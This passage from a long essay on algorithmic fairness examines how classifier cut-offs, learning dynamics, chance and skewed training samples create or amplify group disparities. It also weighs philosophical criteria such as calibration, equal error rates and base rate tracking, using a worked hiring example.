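Wang and Russakovsky then changed only the cut-off. The model had labelled 75.6% of people as men when the true figure was 71.2%, so they moved the cut-off for gender until the shares matched. Measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' more elaborate remedy, which forces the predictions as a whole to stay near the training ratios, had reduced it only to 0.021. Nearly all the amplification in this case came from where the cut-off was set, which is a decision about the procedure.

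Researchers are still changing how they measure bias. *DPA* (2024) trains a second model to predict the label from the group and uses how well that model predicts as the measure of bias. It then divides the increase in bias by the sum of the bias in the data and the bias in the classifier.

### Why networks pick up the easy pattern

A cut-off can exaggerate even a perfect model's scores, but networks can also learn the wrong scores. One reason is simplicity bias, their tendency to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. If group membership is easier to recognise than what the label describes, a network may rely on group membership first.

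*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) tested this with artificial groups, made by inverting some of the images in standard collections. The groups were very easy to recognise: a network could tell which images were inverted with 96% to 100% accuracy. In one experiment, 80% of one group and 20% of the other had a positive label. Early in training, the network was right about images whose label was typical of their group and mostly wrong about the others. Amplification was highest at this stage. Because inversion alone gave the wrong label for one image in five, the network then learned to recognise the objects themselves, and amplification fell.

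They then swapped the roles, so the network had to predict inversion and the objects defined the groups. This made the label easier to recognise than the group, and early training dampened the bias. In a further test, they blended two pictures into each image, one showing the group and one showing the class. The networks amplified the bias only when the group picture was clearly more visible than the class picture.

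Amplification also varied with model size. Very small networks amplified the bias most, medium ones least, and amplification rose again for large ones. Hall and colleagues suspect that small networks can extract only the easy group signal, while large ones have spare capacity and use group membership to become more confident. Amplification also fell and then rose as they increased weight decay, a form of regularisation that penalises large weights to discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. The penalty that minimised amplification was almost three times the one that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tuned for accuracy alone would get more amplification than necessary.

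Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, tested for a different kind of harm, in which a network favours a group that is easier for it to learn even though the groups have the same size and mix of labels. They measured the accuracy gap between groups when a separate network was trained on each, and again when one network was trained on both. The amplification factor is the second gap divided by the first. Across 30 artificial image tasks, the factor was 1.19 for ResNet-18, a widely used image network, and 0.84 for LeNet, a much older and simpler one. LeNet's smaller factor is only weak evidence in its favour, because the network may have been poor at both groups.

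Widening ResNet-18 reduced its factor almost to 1, while weight decay had almost no effect. This does not necessarily contradict the V-shape, because Hall's team linked group to label and measured positive predictions, while Bell and Sagun removed the link and measured accuracy. Bell and Sagun cite earlier work in which extra parameters hurt the worst-off group when such a link was present but helped as the groups became more balanced. It would therefore be unwise to recommend larger or smaller models in general.

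### A theory for regression

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, worked out some of these effects mathematically. They studied ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the features and penalises large weights. To imitate networks of different sizes, they passed the features through a random layer whose width they could vary. Their measure is the same kind of ratio that Bell and Sagun used, with squared error in place of accuracy:

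amplification ratio = |error on B − error on A, one shared model| / |error on B − error on A, separate models|

The theory gives these errors when the numbers of people, features and parameters are all large. It predicts ratios above 1 even for equal-sized groups whose features have no spurious link to the outcome, and simulations matched the predictions closely. When there were more features than people, amplification peaked where the number of parameters equalled the number of people, and larger models still amplified the disparity. In separate runs with three features for every four people, models with more parameters than people generally amplified the disparity and models with fewer generally reduced it. A strong penalty or short training kept the ratio near 1.

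The last prediction fits badly with the results for ResNet-18, which amplified bias most strongly early in training. The theory covers linear models and roughly normal data, so it can't be expected to describe every network. It also concerns errors in predicting a number, whereas a hiring decision applies a cut-off to that number.

Training one model on both groups can also help the group with worse data. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then flipped 5% of the training labels for red digits and 25% for green ones. A network trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red. But a network trained on both did about equally well on each colour, because what it learned from the cleaner red data also applied to the green digits.

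### Scoring English learners

Wang and colleagues measured amplification in a task closer to a real decision. They used 13- and 14-year-olds' written answers from the California Science Test, each scored 0, 1 or 2 by human raters. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers and seldom got the top score. The researchers had about 200,000 answers to each of five questions but trained on only about 1,400 per question, to imitate the small data sets that test developers usually have. By a rough calculation, each training set had between 5 and 26 top-scoring answers by English learners.

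The scoring model was BERT, a language model trained further on these answers, ten times per question with different random starts. On all five questions, BERT widened the gap in the rate of top scores between English learners and other students by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the gap in the human scores.

Their explanation is that training minimises the average error, so each group influences the model in proportion to its share of the data. Answers from top-scoring English learners made up less than 1% of the total. The model may therefore learn that good answers sound like those of fluent speakers. The effect was statistically clear but small. At least nine-tenths of the model's gap was already in the human scores, whatever caused it there.

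### Disparities that come from chance

Two models can differ even when the developer changes nothing on purpose. Wang and Russakovsky note that the random numbers used to start training have relatively little effect on accuracy but seem to affect fairness more. If an auditor tests only one model, the result may therefore be due to chance.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied chance on a large scale. They drew 101 random resamples of a training set, trained a model on each, and applied all 101 to the same test cases. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of these models agree about a person. If B₀ models predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes", out of B in total, it is

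self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

A unanimous vote gives a score of 1, a vote of 90 to 11 gives 0.80, and a vote of 51 to 50 gives just under 0.5. With random forests on the COMPAS data, about half of the defendants scored below 0.7 and nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5. For that quarter, the prediction depended on which resample the developer happened to use. Individual models also had very different error rates by group.

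Cooper's team then combined the models by vote and withheld a prediction whenever self-consistency was below 0.75. A second version averaged the models within groups before combining the groups by vote. On COMPAS with logistic regression, the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants was then between 1.8 and 3 points. In almost every task, the team found disparities near zero without using any method designed to improve fairness. Adult was an exception, with a gap in false negative rates that averaged 6.3 points for single models and was 4.1 or 5.8 points after voting.

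"Close to fair" calls for some caution. Someone still has to decide the withheld cases, and on COMPAS the simpler method would have withheld almost half of all cases. The published rates also look odd. Cooper and colleagues give false negative rates on Adult of 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men, whereas Chen and colleagues found 45% and 39% with the same type of model. The two sets of rates would roughly agree if Cooper and colleagues' figures were shares of everyone in each group instead of shares of the high earners. Only 11% of the women are high earners, so missing 5.3% of all women means missing about 48% of the high-earning ones. For men the figure would be about 37%. If the rates were calculated this way, the remaining gaps are larger than they appear, and on Adult the model misses high-earning women more often than high-earning men.

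Averaging also can't remove a pattern that all the models share. If the employer trained 101 classifiers on resampled records, their offsets would scatter around 1.39, and a majority vote would hold Bs to roughly the same cut-off of 0.69, so the 22-point gap would remain. Averaging can show how much of a disparity is due to chance, so it is a good check before blaming the data or the algorithm.

### Does the procedure only turn a dial?

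People who blame the training distribution can accept most of this. They can reply that the learning procedure only strengthens or weakens a pattern in the data, and that without a base-rate difference, it would have nothing to strengthen or weaken. Hall's experiments fit this reply, since the networks did not amplify anything when inversion carried no information about the label. The small effect in the English-learner study fits it too.

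But in Hall's data, half of the labels were positive and the two groups were about equally easy to classify. Suppose instead that 35% of both groups are qualified, in the records and among the new applicants, but the work test is less informative for Bs. The mean score is +1 for qualified As and −1 for unqualified As, but +0.5 and −0.5 for Bs. A classifier that fits these records exactly, with a cut-off of 0.5, picks 32.6% of As and 24.4% of Bs. It finds 76% of the qualified As and 45% of the qualified Bs. The classifier has created an 8-point gap in selection rates between groups with identical base rates, because weak evidence rarely raises an applicant's estimated probability of being qualified above the cut-off.

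Accuracy on real images shows a similar pattern. Bell and Sagun balanced FairFace, a collection of face photographs, so that the racial groups were equal in size and had the same age distribution. They trained ResNet-18 from scratch to guess people's ages, and it was least accurate on faces that annotators had labelled black. In all but one comparison with another group, the gap was wider than expected from training on each group separately. For faces labelled white, the gaps were narrower than expected. A link between race and age in the training set cannot explain these differences. Error rates also differed widely between groups with nearly equal death rates in Chen and colleagues' intensive-care data.

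How difficult a group is to classify depends partly on the model, though one can still call the gap a data problem because some groups' features or photographs are less informative. Adding more photographs of black faces did reduce the gap on FairFace. But when Bell and Sagun compared ten types of model on the same images, the pairs of classes that were hard to tell apart were only partly the same from model to model. A measure of how far apart the classes lay in the raw data explained about 6% of the variation in accuracy. Someone with only the data could not have predicted which pairs a given model would confuse.

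## The view that unfairness is judged where the classifier is used

Some philosophers and statisticians think that whether a classifier is fair depends on the population that receives its decisions. In their view, the training records and the learning procedure, which the employer settles before any new applicant sends in a CV, aren't enough to decide it, and neither is a balanced test. The offset of −1.39 that the model learned from the records is accurate if 20% of the Bs who apply are qualified, but it makes their scores too low if 50% are.

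### One model in two cities

Suppose the employer uses the classifier in two cities. It still hires As with a work-test result above 0 and Bs with a result above 0.69. Half of the As are qualified in both cities, but 20% of the Bs are qualified in the first city and 50% in the second. Qualified Bs have the same spread of test results in both cities, and so do unqualified Bs. For 1,000 B applicants in each city, the decisions are:

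| | First city (20% qualified) | Second city (50% qualified) |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, hired | 124 | 310 |
| Qualified, turned down | 76 | 190 |
| Unqualified, hired | 36 | 23 |
| Unqualified, turned down | 764 | 477 |

The scores are calibrated in the first city. In the second, every B's odds of being qualified are four times what the model calculates. There, half of the Bs who score 20% are qualified, as are 80% of those who score 50%. By hiring everyone who scores above 50%, the employer in effect requires Bs to have an 80% chance of being qualified, but As only a 50% chance.

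The Bs with test results between 0 and 0.69 would have got the job if they had been As. The first city has 135 of them and a third are qualified, so turning them down loses 44 good workers and avoids 91 bad hires. The second city has 167 of them and two-thirds are qualified, so the same rule mostly turns down people who could do the job.

Long (2020) explains in *Fairness in machine learning* why such a mismatch is unfair. Using miscalibrated scores with one cut-off has the same effect as using calibrated scores with a different cut-off for each group. Long imagines that a COMPAS score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but a 60% chance for black ones. A judge who detained everyone with an 8 would detain black defendants at a lower level of risk than white ones, as if detaining them needlessly mattered less. Long accepts that separate cut-offs can be right if mistakes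 do more harm to one group, but no such difference justifies the higher bar for Bs in the second city.

### What a balanced test takes for granted

A balanced test is a representative sample of the applicants in the second city, but it doesn't match the actual applicants in the first. An employer in the first city who still insists on a balanced test must believe either that the 20% is wrong or that it should not count.

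In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on, which they call the construct space, from the measurements people actually have, the observed space. For example, a college may want to admit students with perseverance but have only their answers to a survey about it. Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so any claim that a procedure is fair relies on an assumption about it.

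One such assumption is "what you see is what you get", that the measurements closely match the real qualities. Another is "we're all equal", that the groups have almost the same distribution of the real qualities, even if their measurements differ. This second assumption can be a factual claim or a moral one, and the mathematics is the same for both. The factual claim might be that the exam questions favour one group. The moral claim might be that the groups do differ in achievement, but only because of things outside their members' control, such as the quality of local schools, so the college should treat them as equal.

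Friedler and colleagues proved that each assumption supports a different remedy. Giving groups the same distribution of decisions avoids discrimination if the groups are equal, but discriminates against the group that performs better if they are not. If the measurements are accurate, it is fair to treat people with similar measurements similarly. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that people who seem to disagree about whether to be fair to individuals or to groups really disagree about these assumptions.

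Both assumptions can be false at once. For example, 35% of Bs might be qualified, and the records might exaggerate a real difference. The correct offset would then be −0.62, less than half the size of the one the model learned, and neither the old records nor a balanced test would represent the applicants.

This also makes it harder to judge a classifier by the population it is used on, because that population's records can be wrong too. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, give the example of two groups that reoffend equally often, although police arrest one more often for the same crimes. A model that predicts arrests accurately could then lead to unjustifiably longer sentences for that group. Likewise, if the prejudiced manager also assesses the new recruits, the classifier may look calibrated in the second city. The relevant base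 rate is the share of people who really are qualified, which may differ from the share the employer records.

### Long's objection to equal error rates

The classifier picks 84% of qualified As and 62% of qualified Bs in both cities, so someone who measures fairness by error rates will find it equally unfair in both. Anyone who defends it in the first city has to argue that a gap in error rates is not unfair in itself. Long argues this for false positive rates.

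Long gives the example of a teacher marking papers from two class sections. Every paper deserves either an A or a B. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives ten Bs in section 1, two of them undeserved, and twenty in section 2, four of them undeserved. A grade of B is therefore correct 80% of the time in both sections. But the teacher gives a B to 10% of the papers that deserve an A in section 1, and to 40% of them in section 2.

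Filbert, a student in section 2 whose A paper got a B, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, since the teacher would have marked his paper the same way. Long argues that people can't complain that the procedure was unfair to their own group if being in the other group would not have helped them.

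Equalising the rates can also have odd results. The teacher would have to raise grades in section 2, or lower them in section 1, just because more papers in section 2 deserve a B. Or suppose a programme gives money to people at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants have a higher base rate of rearrest than white defendants in the COMPAS data, so equal false positive rates would require a higher risk threshold for them. Some Black defendants would then not get money that white defendants at the same risk received.

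These arguments are convincing when the procedure ignores the group. In another of Long's examples, someone predicts people's height from their stride length, and a man and a woman with the same stride are equally likely to be tall. But the employer's classifier uses the group. A member of group B with a test result of 0.5 would have got the job if she were in group A, so she has a good reason to wish she were, even in the first city. Anyone who calls the classifier fair there must also defend counting her group's base rate against her. Long treats the question of which features a classifier may use as a separate one.

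### Hedden's coins

Long's examples involve groups with different base rates, so they don't apply directly to a balanced test. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that a perfectly fair predictor can violate almost every statistical criterion of fairness even when base rates are equal.

1. If fairness required some criterion, no fair predictor could violate it. One fair predictor that violates it is therefore enough to show that fairness does not require it.
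2. Give everyone a coin at random. The coins are weighted differently, and each has a label with its true chance of landing heads. Then send each person at random to room A or room B.
3. Predict from the labels alone. Use the label as the score, and predict heads if it is above 0.5. This method ignores the rooms, and no other method can expect to do as well. Hedden considers it perfectly fair.
4. Suppose 12 people in room A have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land as their labels suggest, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.
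5. The results still differ between the rooms:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| Tails predictions that are correct | 88% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

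6. Fairness therefore requires none of these to be equal.

Hedden considers eleven criteria and finds that this predictor violates ten. It satisfies calibration, because a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance of heads in either room.

The coin example shows that a gap on a balanced test doesn't prove unfairness, but it doesn't show that the employer's classifier is fair. The coin predictor ignores the rooms and is calibrated. The employer's classifier uses the group, and in the second city it fails calibration, the one criterion that Hedden keeps.

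The first city is closer to a case in one of Hedden's footnotes. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all the coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and all those in B 30% of the time. Calibrated scores then have to depend on the room. If fairness can't require both calibration and ignoring the group, Hedden would drop the requirement to ignore the group. Many people would find that harder to accept for race or sex than for rooms.

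### Infra-marginality

The coin predictor does worse in room B because nearly all the coins there are close to fair, while those in room A are easier to predict. This is an example of infra-marginality. An average over everyone above a cut-off depends on both where the cut-off is and how far above it they are, so two groups can have different averages even if the decision-maker treats them identically.

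Infra-marginality was first a problem for outcome tests, which look for discrimination by comparing how often decisions turn out well. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. Half of its white borrowers have an 82% chance and half a 98% chance, while all its minority borrowers have a 98% chance. White borrowers then repay 90% of the time and minority borrowers 98%. An outcome test would suggest that the bank demands more from minority applicants, although the cut-off is the same for everyone.

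Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed an alternative test that estimates each group's cut-off and spread of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make outcome tests misleading in practice. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) points out that the new test's results depend partly on the statistician's assumptions about the form of the model.

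An outcome test would also mislead an auditor in the employer's first city. The employer holds both groups to the same standard there, since the least promising hire from each has a 50% chance of being qualified. But 77% of the Bs it hires are qualified, compared with 84% of the As, which suggests that it is more lenient with Bs. In the second city, 93% of the Bs it hires are qualified, and the test correctly suggests that Bs face a higher bar.

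In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) extend the criticism to error rates. They argue that differences in error rates reflect how risk is spread within each group more than the quality of the decisions.

### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that Hedden's predictor uses information about each person's own coin, whereas a classifier predicts what one person will do from what other people did. In their car insurance example, one model sets a driver's price using only her own record, while another learns from many drivers and might charge her more because people her age have more accidents. They consider the second kind of prediction wrong unless justified, because it treats her as a specimen of a type. Part of the justification might be that the harm from mistakes is in proportion across groups,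 which could require equal error rates. They claim only that Hedden's example can't rule out this requirement.

Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, answers by changing the example slightly. Suppose a factory makes coins in batches, all the coins in a batch have the same bias, and the labels come from tossing other coins in the batch. The predictions now rely on data from other cases, but they seem as fair as before. This is a good reply if the objection is to using data from other cases. But Viganò and colleagues object specifically to judging people by other people's behaviour, and the example involves only coins.

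Other critics object to calibration, the criterion that Hedden doesn't reject. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, points out that everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose that, in the first city, 35% of Bs with a degree are qualified but only 10% of those without one, and that the employer's file doesn't record education. The scores could be right for Bs as a whole but too low for the graduates. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group, so calibration for Bs doesn't settle what a score means for a particular B. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges fairness by the population the classifier is used on, because they also have to say which groups in it matter.

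Fleisher argues that fairness does not always require calibration either. Suppose a city has to decide which houses to clear of lead paint, and black homeowners are more likely to have it in their homes. Missing a house could poison a child, while unnecessary work costs little, so the city gives every house the maximum score. The same score then corresponds to a higher risk for black homeowners than for others, yet nobody has grounds for complaint. Fleisher concludes that we should treat all such criteria as evidence of fairness or unfairness, and that their weight depends on what else we know about the case.

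### Eva's proposal

Benjamin Eva proposed a different criterion in *Algorithmic Fairness and Base Rate Tracking* (2022). As Fleisher quotes it, the difference between the groups' average scores should equal the difference between their base rates. In the first city, As score 50% on average and Bs 20%, which matches their base rates. In the second, Bs score about 35% on average although half of them are qualified, leaving a 15-point gap that the base rates don't justify.

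On a balanced test, Eva's criterion requires equal average scores across groups. Hedden's coins meet it, with an average of 0.5 in both rooms, but the employer's classifier does not. In these two examples, at least, the criterion therefore distinguishes a group whose scores are too low from one that is only harder to predict.

Eva's criterion can also detect exaggerated scores that a weak form of calibration misses. The weak form requires only that people with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group, even if that rate is far from the score. Suppose a bank scores applicants by postcode, giving a default risk of 10% in one and 60% in another, when the true risks are 10% and 12%. If four-fifths of As live in the first postcode and four-fifths of Bs in the second, the groups' average scores are 20% and 50%, but their true default rates differ by only about 1 point. The scores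 therefore fail Eva's criterion, although they satisfy weak calibration.

*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than full calibration but still conflicts with equal error rates except in trivial cases. Base rate tracking depends only on averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out, which Eva accepts. Hu describes Eva's example of an insurer that gives some young and some old drivers the same risk score of 5%, when the true risks are 3.75% for the young and 2.5% for the old. At a score of 10%, the error favours old drivers instead. Eva considers the insurer fair to both age groups overall, but Hu replies that this is little comfort to an old driver who is paying too much.

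Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *Spanning in and Spacing out?*, defend another requirement weaker than calibration, namely that each group's base rate should lie between the lowest and highest scores its members receive. The employer's classifier would meet this requirement in the second city, because some Bs score near 0 and others near 1, so the requirement is too weak to detect the effect of skewed records there.

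### How people judge a gap

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about an imaginary hospital system that predicts cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". The questions varied how accurate a model was when trained on each race alone, and how much training data each race had. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7. The first matched the higher of the two accuracies for both races, the second matched their average for both, and the third kept the accuracy of each race's own model.

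When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred the systems that treated both races alike. When the models' accuracies differed by 10 points, the system that kept the gap got the highest average rating. Its rating was significantly higher than that of the system with equal accuracy at the average level, but its lead over the system with equal accuracy at the higher level was less certain.

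Ratings also varied with how much data each race had. When the race with lower accuracy had a third or a twentieth as much data as the other, keeping the gap still had the highest average rating, but its lead was not statistically significant. When that race had more data, which suggests that its cancers are harder to detect, the lead was significant in three of four comparisons. Participants seemed more willing to accept a gap caused by the difficulty of the task than one caused by uneven data collection.

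The survey never stated the cause of a gap, so participants had to guess it from the quantities of data. It also covered only scarce data, not wrong labels or skewed selection. Most participants had some background in computing or data science, and only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey passed all the checks. Participants often preferred keeping the gap to a system that was better for one race and no worse for the other. Tong and colleagues suggest this is because people treated the first accuracies they saw as a reference point. The results are therefore weak evidence of public opinion and even weaker evidence of what is fair.

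### When a gap on a balanced test would count

Hedden accepts that violating a fairness criterion can be evidence of unfairness, depending on the base rates and on how many people in each group are clear or unclear cases. Long accepts that unequal false positive rates can be a sign of miscalibration or of different base rates. A balanced test rules out different base rates, so a gap between groups on that test should worry both of them more than a gap on ordinary data.

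They would still want to know that the groups have similar base rates where the employer uses the classifier, which the old records can't show. The employer could hire a random sample of applicants and have someone other than the prejudiced manager assess their work. This would also show how well the applicants whom the classifier would have rejected do the job. If Bs turned out to be qualified more often than As with the same score, the scores would be miscalibrated, and Hedden and Long would both have reason to call the classifier unfair.

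Ruling out infra-marginality would also help. Hedden concedes that real groups with equal base rates, unlike the two rooms, probably have a fairly similar spread of risk, so infra-marginality is less likely to explain a large gap. The direction of the errors gives a rough clue. An offset that is too low reduces both the true and the false positive rate, as it does for Bs. In room B, where the coins are harder to predict, the true positive rate is lower but the false positive rate is higher.

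*Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) gives an invented example of insurance claims that resembles room B. A third of men's claims and a third of women's claims are fraudulent. The system catches 50% of men's fraudulent claims but 29% of women's, and wrongly flags 21% of men's honest claims but 43% of women's. A wrong base rate for women would not explain this pattern. The insurer should first check whether it has too little data on women or data that are less informative about their claims.

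Retraining on undistorted records is a more direct check. It would close the employer's gap but not the one in Hedden's rooms, where the predictor already uses the true chances.

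## When a skewed selection of training cases shows up on a balanced test

The views first disagree about base-rate gaps caused by missing people. In the employer's file, group B's 20% base rate could arise because three-quarters of the qualified Bs are missing, even though every label is correct. If the training distribution determines how a classifier treats the groups, the classifier should reproduce that gap among equally qualified applicants. If the features and the learning procedure matter as much, some classifiers trained on such a file should still treat the groups almost alike. Researchers have found both results, as well as cases where a decision-maker's bias against a group leads the algorithm to favour that group.

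### Students missing from the records

Legast and colleagues ran the most direct test, using their nearly balanced student records and undistorted test data. Males were the disadvantaged group throughout.

| Data set | Students | Share male | Overall pass rate | Male minus female pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese course | 649 | 41% | 85% | −5.7 points |
| Portuguese course, balanced | 532 | 50% | 81% | 0 |
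| Online science course | 7,040 | 82% | 48% | −2.5 points |
| Online social science course | 7,632 | 12% | 49% | −2.6 points |

Besides removing males at random, the researchers tried self-selection, which removed mostly low-scoring males, and malicious selection, which removed passing males and failing females. For each method, they removed anywhere from none to all of the eligible people. The main results come from random forests with trees at most six levels deep, which were more accurate and stable than the single trees and neural networks they also tried.

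To see how much the features matter, the researchers repeated the online-course experiments without the most informative ones, such as assignment counts and logins. This left nine background features, including region, age band and previous education.

| Students removed | Online courses, all features | Online courses, background features only | Portuguese course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Males at random | Negligible effect | Negligible effect | Small effect |
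| Mostly low-scoring males | Negligible effect | Clear disparities | Less fair |
| Passing males and failing females | Very little effect until extreme levels | Large disparities | Little effect up to a threshold |

Random removal has little effect because it doesn't change boys' pass rate, so the classifier has no new difference between the sexes to learn. The small effect in the balanced Portuguese data came from the smaller number of records, which made the forest predict "pass" more often. In the full Portuguese data, where boys already passed slightly less often, random removal increased the harm from that existing difference.

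### Offset against evidence

Malicious selection does create an offset. If half of each group passes, and the selection removes half of the passing males and half of the failing females, the males' odds of passing fall from 1:1 to 1:2 and the females' odds rise to 2:1. The females' odds are then four times the males', which is an offset of log 4, or 1.39, as in the employer's example. In general, removing a share s of the passing males and the same share of the failing females produces an offset of 2 × log[1/(1 − s)].

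The work-test model from the employer's example shows what such offsets do on a balanced test. The last three columns give the percentage-point gap in selection rates for three strengths of evidence. The means are for qualified and unqualified people.

| Share removed | Offset | Means ±0.5 | Means ±1 | Means ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.45 | 16 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1.39 | 46 | 17 | 2 |
| 90% | 4.61 | 96 | 54 | 7 |
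| 99% | 9.21 | 100 | 90 | 20 |

When the features are strong, the gap stays small until nearly everyone eligible is missing from the training data, but when they are weak, it is already serious when a fifth are missing. Legast and colleagues found the same pattern, although real features are messier than a single test score. They compared results for the same students with and without the best features, which is good evidence for this explanation because only the features changed.

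The forests also relied more on sex as the selection became more skewed, even where their predictions hardly changed. Legast and colleagues measured this reliance by the share of trees that used sex as a feature. In the work-test model with strong features and half the eligible people missing, the two groups' cut-offs are −0.17 and +0.17. Group membership changes everyone's score, but only the roughly 2% of applicants whose test results fall between the cut-offs would get a different decision in the other group.

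Self-selection works in the opposite direction, so the offset favours males. When the classifiers used only background features, this increased the disparity between the sexes most in the social science course, where males were a small minority. In the science course, where males were 82% of students, it caused larger drops in overall accuracy and in the consistency of predictions for similar students.

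Legast and colleagues also tested leaving all males out of the training data. After malicious selection, this brought the disparities close to zero in every data set, although accuracy fell where the data were scarce or the features weak. A forest trained without males can't learn an offset for them. The method works only if the features mean the same thing for both sexes.

The effect of the amount of data is harder to isolate because, as Legast and colleagues acknowledge, the Portuguese and online-course data also differ in pass rates and in the share of males. Before any selection, the balanced Portuguese data had about 320 students for training, including roughly 130 boys who passed. Removing 90% of those boys leaves about 13, which is very little to learn from. But the high pass rate probably helps to explain the threshold too. Passes outnumber fails by more than four to one among boys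 in this data, so the selection has to remove over three-quarters of the boys who passed before most of the remaining boys are ones who failed.

Blum and Stangl derived a sharper threshold. In their model, each person's features point to "qualified" or "unqualified", and they are wrong with probability η. The records keep only a share β of the qualified Bs. Among Bs who look qualified, the ratio of qualified to unqualified people in the records is then

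β(1 − η) : η

If most of the Bs who look qualified in the records are qualified, the most accurate rule for the records still picks every B who looks qualified. If most of them are unqualified, it rejects all Bs. The employer's file keeps a quarter of the qualified Bs, so the rule changes when η, the share of the time that features are wrong, passes 20%. At 19%, the missing people make no difference to the decisions, but at 21%, no B gets a job. If the features were never wrong, the rule would stay the same under any selection that left enough qualified Bs to learn from. Real features vary in strength from person to person, so disparities usually grow more gradually in practice.

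### How much reaches the scores

A classifier's scores can change a lot even when its decisions change little. Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues (2023) measured the scores in *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*. They used the COMPAS data on 7,214 defendants to predict rearrest within two years from sex, race, age, type of charge and number of earlier offences. They left the test data unchanged but resampled women's records in the training data to multiply the odds of rearrest by a factor Δ, from 1 to 10.

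If P is a woman's true probability of rearrest, a model that fits the resampled records exactly will predict

ΔP / (ΔP + 1 − P)

The skewed selection adds log Δ to a woman's predicted log-odds. If Δ is 4, a woman whose true risk is 20% gets a score of 50%, and one whose true risk is 60% gets 86%.

Ravishankar and colleagues then ran an auditing program that searches combinations of characteristics for the subgroup whose predicted risks most exceed its actual rearrests. The program compares each subgroup's scores with that subgroup's own outcomes, so the test works even when base rates differ. Over 100 runs with logistic regression, the excess for women almost exactly matched the theoretical prediction, and once Δ was large enough, the program identified women as the affected group. Random forests gave similar results.

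The choice of model mattered much more when the researchers distorted only white women's records. A random forest learned most of this pattern. The logistic regression couldn't, because it had one coefficient for sex and one for race but none for the combination. Instead, it learned a smaller offset for all women and another for all white people. This inflated white women's scores less but spread the error to black women and white men, whose records the researchers hadn't distorted. Adding a term for white women made the regression match the theory again. So two procedures can learn different patterns from the same skewed sample, and the one that reproduces less of the original bias can still introduce errors for other groups.

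These results are compatible with those of Legast and colleagues. A sampling bias can carry over fully into a model's scores and still change few decisions. Whether that is reassuring depends on how people use the model. If a bank sets interest rates by score, every member of the affected group pays a higher rate because of the offset, including those far from any cut-off.

A second experiment used a real selection process, the New York police's stops of pedestrians suspected of carrying weapons. Of 760,489 stops, the 4.8% with at least a 10% estimated chance of finding a weapon accounted for 46% of the weapons found. Ravishankar and colleagues trained a forest on all stops to predict whether the person was Black, then tested it on only the high-chance stops. It predicted "Black" too often, though the auditing program's measure of the excess was about 16% below the theoretical value. The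 experiment shows that skewed stops distort predictions, but because the forest predicted race, not risk, it doesn't measure how a risk model would treat each race.

### A missing case looks like one that never existed

A model that learns log Δ cannot distinguish, from the records alone, whether it came from the sampling or from a real difference between the groups. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) compared these two causes for outlier detection, in which a program flags unusual cases, such as possible fraud, without labelled examples. They simulated two groups of 1,000 people with equal shares of outliers, then deleted up to 80% of group B's outliers. They also simulated groups whose outlier rates really differed. The errors followed a similar pattern in both simulations.

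All four detectors flagged more of group B than its remaining outliers justified, so flags on Bs were less reliable. A classifier trained on labels would instead learn that outliers are rare among Bs and flag fewer of them. The study by Ding and colleagues supports the point that a sampling gap can mimic a real one, but because it tested the detectors on the same distorted data they had searched, it can't show what would happen to new groups with equal rates.

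### When a biased decision determines who gets a label

In these experiments, the researchers knew everyone's label before removing anyone from the data. In practice, a label often exists only if someone made a particular decision. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, credit and content moderation.

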